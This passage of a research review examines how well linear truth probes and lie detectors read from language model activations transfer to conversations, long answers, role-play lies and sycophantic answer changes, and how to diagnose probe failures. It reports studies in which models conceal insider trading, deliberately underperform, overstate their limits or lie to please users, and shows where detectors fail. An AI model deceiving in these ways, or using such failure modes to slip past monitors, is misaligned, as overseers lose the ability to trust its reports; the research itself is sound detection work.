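The results from two other question sets were no better. For TruthfulQA, the procedure left 842 answers from Llama 2-7b and 331 from OPT-6.7b. Probes trained on half of these answers were 48% to 54% accurate, and those trained on statements were 46% to 57% accurate. With so few test sentences, both ranges are consistent with guessing. This is the closest result to a test of statement-trained probes on TruthfulQA, but it provides little evidence about newer models or the benchmark's own answers.

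Servedio and colleagues used five topics from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, including the Rhine and the immune system. Accuracy on individual topics and layers ranged from 40% to 56% for probes trained on answers and from 44% to 71% for probes trained on statements, though the 71% comes from only 72 sentences. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, the statement-trained probes averaged 59% over the five topics, compared with 51% for the answer-trained probes. The answer-trained probes had only a few hundred training examples, so this comparison also suggests that a lack of data held them back.

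### Why a newer study found better results

Bao and colleagues also tested statement-trained probes on sampled TriviaQA answers and reported success. Filtering the answers with a probe raised the share of correct ones from 55% to 64%. The two studies differ in at least four important ways.

| | Servedio and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b | Llama-3.1-8B |
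| Text before the answer | None | Solved examples and the question |
| Questions | Those answered correctly about half the time | No filter by difficulty |
| Main measure | Accuracy | AUROC and calibration |

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so what follows is an inference about how much each contributes.

The choice of measure makes the results look further apart than they are. Suppose a probe's scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With equally many correct and wrong answers, the best possible accuracy and the AUROC are then

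accuracy = Φ(d / 2), AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 59% corresponds to a d of about 0.46 and an AUROC of about 0.63. That is just below the minimum of about 0.64 calculated earlier from the filtering results of Bao and colleagues, though their true value is probably higher.

The newer model probably helped too. Servedio and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as one of their two models, and Bao and colleagues' probes had already failed on negated statements in that model.

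Reading the answer after its question could also help, since the activations can then contain information about how well the two fit. But they can also contain information about how hard the question is, and without a filter on difficulty, this alone can produce a high score. For example, with two questions and ten sampled answers to each, a probe could do well by giving all the answers to the harder question the same low score and all the answers to the easier one the same high score.

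| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe is right about 18 of the 20 answers, an accuracy of 90%. Nine of the ten correct answers belong to the easy question and nine of the ten wrong ones to the hard question, so its AUROC is

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90,

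counting ties as half. Yet the probe can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. The half-right filter would remove both questions. If the same probe instead scored two questions with five correct and five wrong answers each, its AUROC would be

0.5 × 0.5 + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50.

The example is extreme, but the effect is still large with a more realistic mix. If each question's share of correct answers is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a probe that detects only this share has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

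A model's activations contain information about how difficult a question is for it. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sampled several answers to each question and called the question "known" if all were correct and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes separated the two groups accurately from the middle layers onwards. The study left out questions with mixed results, so it tested only the extremes, where difficulty is easiest to detect. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions in between. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) goes further and argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model recalls knowledge, not whether what it says is true.

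Detecting difficulty does little to help a probe classify its training statements. A typical collection contains both a true and a false statement about the same city, so the city's obscurity doesn't help to tell them apart. But the probe's scores on answers may still depend on difficulty. If the model has learned little about a city, its activations for the true and false statements may both lie between the two classes. Answers to hard questions would then get intermediate scores, whether correct or not, and rank below correct answers to easy ones.

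Detecting hard questions is useful for warning users or withholding doubtful answers, and real questions vary in difficulty. But it doesn't help with choosing between two answers to the same question. The unfiltered test therefore suits a probe used to decide when to withhold an answer, while the half-right test is closer to the task of picking the best of several samples. The half-right test is also unusually hard, because it selects questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong.

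### Probes trained on a model's answers

Other studies train probes directly on a model's answers, labelled as correct or incorrect. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes worked best at the exact answer tokens. In Mistral-7b-instruct, the correctness signal is strong just after the question, weakens as the reply begins and peaks at the exact answer. On TriviaQA, a probe that reads the answer has an AUROC only 0.09 higher than one that reads the question alone. In Llama-3-8b-instruct, the difference is 0.06.

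They also tested whether such a probe can choose between answers to the same question. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and took the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. Because all the candidates answered the same question, the probe could not choose between them by detecting how hard the question was. Accuracy still improved on TriviaQA, mathematics problems and a test of gender bias. In some cases, it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions that the model usually answered wrongly, or for which a correct and a wrong answer were about equally common.

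The second group is similar to the half-right questions of Servedio and colleagues, so activations can contain usable information about such questions. Orgad and colleagues may have got a better result because they used newer models, kept the question in the text, or read the exact answer token. They also trained their probe on answers to the same kind of question, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe trained on statements could do as well.

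Even these probes are poor at identifying consistent mistakes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict the pattern in a model's 30 answers to a question. Across four models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that led to many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A widely believed falsehood could easily lead a model to repeat a wrong answer this often.

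### Transfer from one kind of question to another

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most results looked better than guessing, partly because the researchers reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to include cases where a probe ranks answers the wrong way round. By this measure, a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 gets 0.7, and no probe can score below 0.5.

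A better comparison is with the lowest score the model gave to any of the exact answer tokens when it generated them, which requires no training. The transferred probes rarely beat this method, and the exceptions were mainly between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions, and among three sets that test common sense. Some results fit no pattern. For example, probes transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics, but less well from mathematics to TriviaQA.

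*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found similar groups among seven datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Most other pairs had a similarity below 0.5. Probes for biology and mathematics questions worked poorly outside their subjects.

The paper trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, to see which parts of the activation the probes used. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap is limited evidence that two probes use different information, because when several numbers in an activation carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

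A further test in the paper avoids this problem. It took the directions θ₁ to θ₆ from six of the datasets and looked for the combination

θ = α₁θ₁ + ... + α₆θ₆

that best separated correct from wrong answers in the seventh. Even with labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights α, the result was worse than a probe trained on that dataset directly. The direction it needed was therefore not simply a mixture of the others. Training one probe on all seven datasets together came close to the separate probes, though. A single direction can thus serve several kinds of question fairly well if its training data include all of them.

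In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for science exam questions from ARC-Challenge, biology questions from MMLU, and questions from TruthfulQA in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. To find each direction, they took 50 questions and, for each one, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct answer. They then averaged the 50 differences and scaled the result to length 1. The answers came from the datasets, not the models.

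The cosine between directions for two different kinds of question never exceeded 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B it never exceeded 0.10. The directions transferred better than one would expect from such low cosines. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction chose the right answer to biology questions 20 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, its advantage was only 5 points, compared with 42 for a direction from TruthfulQA itself. On common-sense sentence completions, the ARC direction did 11 points worse than the probabilities.

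With only 50 questions, some of the low similarity could be noise. Armstrong and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the average difference divided by the standard deviation of a single number in it. For Llama-3.1-8B the ratio is 11.2 and each activation has 4,096 numbers. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, noise makes up

4,096 / (50 × 11.2²) = 0.65

of the squared length of the estimated direction. Two independent estimates of the same direction would then have an average cosine of only about 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, if both were equally noisy. The measured values of 0.10 and below are still clearly lower, so the directions do seem to differ, but they may be less close to orthogonal than they look. On the other hand, doubling the number of ARC questions did not improve accuracy in the two smaller models for which Armstrong and colleagues report a direct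 comparison, which suggests that noise was not a serious handicap there.

### What this implies for statement-trained probes

A linear probe has one direction, and these studies found no single direction that works well for every kind of question unless the training data cover them all. A probe trained on statements is therefore most likely to work on questions that require the same kind of factual recall as those statements. For example, a probe trained on facts about cities and chemical elements may well work on trivia, but there is little reason to expect good results on arithmetic or common sense.

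Probes trained on statements may transfer to answers better than probes trained on one set of answers transfer to another. As with TruthfulQA, a probe trained on answers can learn clues that hold only for its own dataset, such as the difficulty of a question. Paired statements remove many of these clues.

A probe built from question-answer pairs can work on supplied answers and still fail on answers the model writes itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to pick one. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. They did not report the accuracy of a random choice among the five, which would probably have been lower than that of the most probable answer. The direction may therefore have carried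 some information, though not enough to be useful.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute this result to the format of the answers. The ARC answers are short, while the model often wrote replies such as "The answer to that question is the Battle of Hastings, which took place in...", and they applied the direction to the last token. They suggest computing the direction from answers in the same format as the generated ones, but did not test this. Shortening the replies or applying the direction to the exact answer token would be just as easy. If neither helped, the plausibility of the model's mistakes would be a more likely cause than the format.

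## Results on conversations, long answers and deliberate falsehoods

The tests so far mostly used short answers and usually applied the probe at the end of the answer. In a conversation, other text may follow the answer. A long answer can mix true and false claims, and a model may state a falsehood in response to its instructions or the user's opinions. Probes trained on statements detect short lies fairly well at the end of a conversation. They do poorly when small talk follows the lie, and they are only slightly better than guessing on answers that a model changes to please the user.

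### Falsehoods followed by small talk

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens took 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, some of them negated, and built three formats of short conversation that end with an assistant claiming one of the statements. They then lengthened each format by adding small talk after the claim. The conversations were scripted, so neither of the models they studied, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, had written the falsehoods.

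They trained a logistic regression probe on the statements from all topics but one, then applied it to the last token of the conversations about the remaining topic. They repeated this for every topic and averaged the accuracies. The probe transferred well to the short conversations, especially in Ministral, but very poorly to the longer ones.

A probe trained on one of the short conversation formats also did poorly on the longer ones, so the change from statements to conversations doesn't explain this failure. A shifted threshold doesn't explain it either, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations for each format and topic. The last token must therefore contain too little information about the earlier claim, or contain it along a different direction.

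Suppose an assistant says "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the user thanks it, and it replies "You're welcome." The activation at the final full stop helps the model predict what comes next, and the capital of Australia has little bearing on that.

Small talk after the answer can't change the activation at the full stop following "Sydney", so anyone who knows where the answer ends can apply the probe there and get the same score as in the short conversation. The failure matters when nobody has marked the claim, for example when a probe screens whole conversations.

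To help probes trained on short conversations work on long ones, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. The probes then did much better on long conversations. This held for all three formats and both models, including when the training and test formats differed. Accuracy dropped slightly in some cases where a probe was trained on one short format and tested on another.

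A control phrase asking the model to count the letters in the conversation also helped, but consistently less than the phrase about truth. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving every text the same ending, and the rest from prompting the model to consider whether the preceding text is true. Poulis and colleagues found no benefit from unrelated instructions, perhaps because their texts already ended the same way.

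With the closing phrase, the probe gives one score for the whole conversation, so it cannot show which sentence is false. The model must also process the extra text, and the probe may detect the model's own verdict, as with other requests for a judgement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested only simple lies and models of 8 billion parameters, and their probe still depends on centring.

### Conversations that reverse the score

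Reading the probe at the end of the answer removes the effect of later text, but not of earlier text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that earlier turns can reverse a probe's ranking. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the word "Yes" or "No" after questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" This probe had an easier task than one trained on statements, because it was trained on the same question-and-answer format it was tested on.

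Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. After that, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions higher than right ones. It had apparently learned to detect which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. They therefore added opposite-day examples with the correct labels to the probe's training data, to obtain a direction that did not depend on this instruction.

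They then inserted longer conversations before the test questions. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. To measure the effect, they added up the differences in score between the right answer a⁺ and the wrong answer a⁻ to each question q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, even though the training data included opposite-day examples.

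The labels for consciousness are open to dispute, since one of the questions is whether the model experiences qualia, or subjective feelings. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the model's answers to them changed too. It answered 78% of them correctly without the conversation and none after it, while its accuracy on general science only fell from 99% to 95%. So the probe went wrong on the same topic as the model, where a user would need a warning.

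Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal using scripts the model hadn't written, and a conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in its knowledge.

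The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion one, so results from small models may make probes look more robust than they are. If an answer makes sense by itself, one precaution is to score it again directly after its question, without the rest of the conversation. A large difference between the two scores would show that the conversation affects the score, but not which score is right.

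### Choosing tokens in a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and there are three main ways to score it. The simplest is to read the last token, but this works only if that token summarises everything before it, and the small-talk experiment suggests that it often doesn't.

Another way is to average over all the tokens. For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations first or the scores afterwards:

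w · (h₁ + ... + hₙ) / n = (w · h₁ + ... + w · hₙ) / n.

This holds as long as converting to a probability is the last step. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) used this approach to judge whole replies. Its probe was trained on simple statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. A reply counted as deceptive if its average score passed a threshold.

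Averaging token scores works well when a whole reply is deceptive, but it dilutes a single error. Suppose a false claim takes up five tokens of a 100-token answer, its tokens score two standard deviations away from the others, and the scores vary independently. The error then moves the average by 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.1, while the average has a standard deviation of 1 / √100 = 0.1. This gives an AUROC of about 0.76. If the same error occurs in a 400-token answer, AUROC falls to 0.64. Neighbouring tokens in real text have correlated scores, which would usually make the result worse.

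The remaining option is to score each claim separately. The rest of the answer no longer dilutes the error, but someone has to find the claims, and every additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 true claims is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

Scores for separate claims are therefore better suited to highlighting doubtful passages than to rejecting whole answers.

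### Invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of full claims. An entity has clear boundaries in the text, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it. Methods that check claims usually rewrite the text as separate statements, which no longer line up with the original tokens.

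To get labels, Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities and searched the web for evidence. An entity without enough support counted as invented.

Their linear probe gives every token a probability and scores each entity by its highest token probability. Training starts by fitting each token to its label and gradually shifts to fitting this highest score, so the probe doesn't have to flag "born" in "born in 2002" if only the last digits are wrong. Sadeghi and Becker also took the highest score over a TruthfulQA answer and got worse results, but their direction came from the last token alone.

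The table compares the AUROC of linear probes with that of the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. Two use the model's next-token probabilities, and the third samples several continuations and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: uncertainty | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
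| Long medical answers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The probes were clearly better on long answers, but a simple uncertainty measure was slightly better on trivia in the smaller model. The training data included long and short answers but no medical or mathematical ones.

In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on short trivia answers and others only on long answers. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones. Training on more short answers improved them but didn't close the gap. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed the others by less than 0.05. Training on long answers is therefore the safer choice, although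 labeling them costs more.

Question difficulty may explain some of this asymmetry, because detecting hard questions doesn't help a probe distinguish a real name from an invented one in the same answer. The experiment did not include statement-trained probes.

Even probes trained on the right data make many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the linear probe for the 70B model flagged 65% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If 20 of 100 entities are invented, it would flag 13 invented entities and 8 real ones, so about 38% of the flagged entities would be real.

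Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors.

Labeling entities also misses some kinds of falsehood. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false although Australia and Sydney both exist. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, which makes it unclear what counts as an entity.

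Obeso and colleagues also used a stronger detector, made by training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe, to stop Llama-3.3-70B when it seemed about to invent something. Without the detector, the model tried to answer about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but any worthwhile reduction in invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

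### Lies told in a role

A probe might do better on deliberate lies than on honest mistakes, because the model has the right answer available when it lies. *Truth is Universal* tested this with a method called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). TTPD learns from simple statements and uses the two directions described earlier. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. TTPD treats an activation as roughly

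h ≈ μ + t · g + t · p · r,

where μ is the average for the topic, g is the general truth direction and r is the one that reverses with negation. True and false affirmative statements then differ by 2(g + r), and negated ones by 2(g − r), so training on both kinds allows TTPD to separate g.

The test used 52 role-play scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), in which background text leads a model to lie or to tell the truth. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies. In the first published summary, TTPD classified 95% of the replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a truth direction without labels. The *Truth is Universal* conference paper reports 94% for TTPD. Each scenario accounts for almost two percentage points, so the two figures are effectively the same.

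This is the best result for a statement-trained probe on text that a model wrote itself. The test was favourable, though, because, as Ichmoukhamedov and Martens point out, the scenarios had a similar structure and all ended with the lie or the truth. When they applied TTPD to conversations with small talk after the lie, it transferred as poorly as logistic regression.

A probe can also give a lie a high score for reasons other than deceit. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* tested a probe trained on facts and lies and found that it also flagged fiction. The probe caught most lies but raised too many false alarms, as if it detected any text that was not a recalled fact. Adding other kinds of text to the training data reduced false alarms on those kinds but not on others.

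A truth probe can also miss deception if the model misleads someone with true statements or by leaving out an important fact. No sentence in such a reply is false, so even a perfect truth probe would give it a high score.

### Answers changed to please the user

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of lies. They trained logistic regression probes on five kinds of true and false text: definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, facts within fictional stories and judgements of right and wrong. The first four are still statements, although inside a chat template in which the user says "Please tell me a fact." and the assistant replies with the statement. The probes used activations averaged over the reply, which had transferred best among the five kinds of text.

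In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The probes also worked well on fictional facts. This is consistent with the finding that a lie detector can flag fiction, because AUROC compares true and false statements within the fictional set. All the fictional statements could score lower than ordinary facts, and a threshold chosen for facts would then flag them all.

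The probes also transferred to most of the earlier honesty benchmarks, in which a model writes its own lies to reach a goal. In one benchmark, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a test.

They had much more trouble with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. To study it, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then repeated the questions, each preceded by the biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who states an answer. The model usually kept its original answer and changed to the user's only 8.5% of the time.

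Ying and colleagues built pairs in which the biography and the question are the same and the model agrees with the user both times. Comparing replies that agree with the user to replies that don't would instead have produced a probe for agreement.

| | Model's first answer | User's answer | Model's final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | A | D | D | Lie |
| Unchanged answer | A | A | A | Honest |

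A probe that detects only agreement gives both replies the same score. To tell them apart, it has to respond to the conflict between the final answer and the one the model gave by itself.

For this test, Ying and colleagues trained the probes on the first four kinds of text, without the moral judgements. AUROC on the changed answers was 0.62 in the chat version of the 70B model and 0.59 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.74 in the base versions of both models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. They conclude that chat training moves sycophantic answers further away from other falsehoods. In two pairs of Qwen models, however, the same difference appeared only when they restricted the probe's weights more strongly.

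The format probably contributes to the low scores. The replies end in an option letter, the questions are hard, and statement-trained probes do worse on lettered questions even without a biography. But the base models were tested on the same kind of question, so the format alone doesn't explain why the chat models did worse.

The labels could also be at fault, since "lie" here means an answer that differs from the model's first one, which may itself be wrong. To check this, Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the results were almost the same.

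A further doubt is whether every changed answer is a lie at all. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that a hint from the user sometimes changes an answer at random, so labels based on changes alone include many cases that are not sycophancy. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the model to be fairly confident of its answer. Even if a quarter of the remaining changes were random and the probe could only guess on them, an overall AUROC of 0.62 would mean

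(0.62 − 0.25 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.66

on the real lies. Noise of this size would not change the conclusion.

Probes trained on the sycophancy data itself had an AUROC above 0.95 on new pairs, so the activations distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones. However, these probes could be detecting the user's suggestion rather than the model's reply, because the user suggests an answer the model would not have chosen in every changed case, and the one it would have chosen in every unchanged case. Cases in which the user suggests D and the model still answers A would help to distinguish these two explanations.

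### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain, including on sycophancy and on the set where the user expects falsehoods. A single direction can therefore cover all these cases, although training on one kind of text doesn't produce it. However, steering along this direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

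The combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of falsehood in the test. Hopkins and colleagues tried a harder task, detecting kinds that were absent from the training data. Instead of using probes, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a conversation contained a lie. Training on half of the kinds of lie raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on new examples of those kinds, but AUROC on the other half was only 0.70 to 0.75. This was barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning, and more varied training data didn't help.

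Detectors transferred mostly between kinds of falsehood that were similar on the surface. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on a model's denials that it could draw pictures with text characters helped with deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also claims to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Linear probes had similar trouble in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. After the contest, the group ran five probes on a broad collection of lies, including factual lies, kept secrets and hidden actions by AI agents. Each probe did very well on some of the data but ranked lies as more honest than truthful replies on at least one dataset. Reversing the sign of the score would fix such a case, but knowing when to reverse it requires labeled data.

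EleutherAI got better results from a second language model, the judge, which read only the text. The judge first answered the question, then listed the claims in the reply and assessed whether they were deceptive. Its average AUROC was 0.93, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised this to 0.95. The best of the organisers' baseline probes averaged 0.64. But the judge could check many of the lies against its own knowledge, and this advantage would shrink if the suspect model knew much more than the judge.

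## Finding out why a probe failed on a new format

Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities has an AUROC of 0.98 on new statements of the same kind, but only 0.65 on a trivia benchmark. The benchmark differs from the training data in format, topic, difficulty and the source of its wrong answers, and any of these could explain the low score. The fix depends on the cause. For example, changing the threshold doesn't help if the probe ranks answers at random, and better training statements don't help if the model never learned the answers.

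### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, a researcher can keep the facts fixed and change one property of the text at a time. Take 200 questions about capitals for which the model sometimes writes the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. These give three tests of the same probe:

| Test | Text with the right answer | Text with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Oslo." |
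| Question-answer pairs | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Canberra." | The same question with "Answer: Oslo." |
| Model-written answers | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Canberra." | The same question with "Answer: Sydney." |

The question-answer pairs differ from the statements only in format. The step to model-written answers replaces the random wrong city with one the model proposed and changes nothing else. The next table gives invented AUROC values and a likely interpretation of each pattern.

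| Statements | Question-answer pairs | Model-written answers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.64 | The format causes most of the loss |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | The model's own mistakes are too plausible for the probe |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | The cause is the benchmark's topics or difficulty |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | The probe fails on these facts even as statements |
| 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.10 | The probe ranks answers the wrong way round in the new format |

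If all three scores are high, the next step is to rewrite some benchmark questions as statements and compare easy and hard ones within one topic. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences mean little.

The changes can also interact. Measuring this requires testing the remaining combination, statements with the model's own mistakes ("The capital of Australia is Sydney."). Suppose the new format alone lowers AUROC by 0.04, the plausible mistakes alone lower it by 0.12, and both together lower it by 0.32. Then half of the loss, 0.32 − 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.16, appears only when the two changes occur together.

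In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used such a grid for a probe meant to detect whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary user's request. Such probes usually learn from exam questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. When Devbunova rewrote users' requests in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests, so it had learned the layout. After training on both layouts for both purposes, the probe misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the conversational test prompts. However, those test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

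### Is only the threshold wrong?

A high AUROC with low accuracy at the old threshold points to a threshold shift, which centring or a few labelled answers can repair. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that putting statements in a chat template shifted the scores but preserved their ranking. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the ranking was preserved only in deeper layers, such as layer 56, and fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, so it is worth testing several layers before concluding that the ranking is lost.

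A threshold problem can also lower AUROC if the shift differs between topics. Suppose the right and wrong answers to a history question score 5 and 3, while those to a sports question score 2 and 0. The probe ranks the answers perfectly within each topic. When the topics are combined, the right sports answer ranks below the wrong history answer, and AUROC falls to 3/4.

A measure from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question:

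K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

They compute K for each question and average the results. In the example, K is 1, so the probe could choose between answers to a question even though no single threshold works for both topics. The opposite pattern, a high AUROC with a K near 0.5, suggests that the probe mainly detects which questions are hard.

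An AUROC far below 0.5 means the activations still contain something related to truth, since reversing the scores would give a good ranking. For example, in the game used in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model should report a secret value of 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a Gemma model that had learned the game through rewards, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the same activations perfectly.

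In the allies' conversations, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe that fits the labels could have learned either one. Similarly, a probe trained on ordinary statements could have learned what is true or what a reader would expect. The experiment is an easy case, because the prompt stated the secret value and the better probe had about twice as many training examples.

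### Does an in-format probe do better?

If the ranking is poor, the next step is to train a new probe on labelled examples in the new format. The two answers to a question should be both in the training set or both in the test set, and the layer should be chosen again for the new probe.

If a probe trained on the new format scores well but the statement-trained probe scores poorly, the activations separate right from wrong answers along a direction the statement-trained probe missed. Adding examples of the new format to the training data may then help. If both probes score poorly, the signal is probably weak at that token and layer, and the next step is to try another position, such as the exact answer.

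Too little training data can also make an in-format probe fail, as probably happened with Bao and colleagues' MMLU probes. Labels for questions the model can't answer make the problem worse. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained mostly on questions that the model answered correctly with its most probable answer. They used that answer as the positive example and sampled more answers until they found a wrong one to use as the negative example.

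The formats may share a truth direction even if the gap between the two probes is large. Ying and colleagues found such gaps for sycophantic answers, but a single probe trained on all their kinds of text worked on each kind.

Retraining can even create a difference that isn't in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested 14 versions of a system prompt with the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Probes retrained on the allies' conversations for each version had AUROCs ranging from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rivals' conversations. A single probe, trained on one further version and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. A comparison of formats should therefore report the unchanged probe's score alongside any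 retrained probe's score.

It also helps to include a case where the right result is known. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to test whether models believed false facts that researchers had implanted in them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes rated the implanted falsehoods as rather true, but they also gave high ratings to the same falsehoods in the unmodified model, so the probes may have transferred poorly to multiple-choice questions. For question answering, a similar control is a set of easy questions that the model always answers correctly, because a probe failure on those can't be due to the model's lack of knowledge.

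### Is the task too hard?

A model may store every fact a question requires and still not have computed the answer by the token the probe reads. Poulis and colleagues tested this with tasks that all rely on the same facts about which city is in which country. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple city facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts and counting over two cities. It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

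As described earlier, training on the two-city version didn't solve the problem. Since probes for two cities are almost perfect on their own task, the loss on five cities has two parts:

| Probe and task | AUROC | Reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on two cities | about 1.0 | |
| Trained and tested on five cities | 0.82 | The signal is weaker |
| Trained on two cities, tested on five | 0.57 | The probe has the wrong direction |

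Better training data alone could recover at most the second part of this loss, from 0.57 to about 0.82. A different token, layer or kind of probe might raise that limit.

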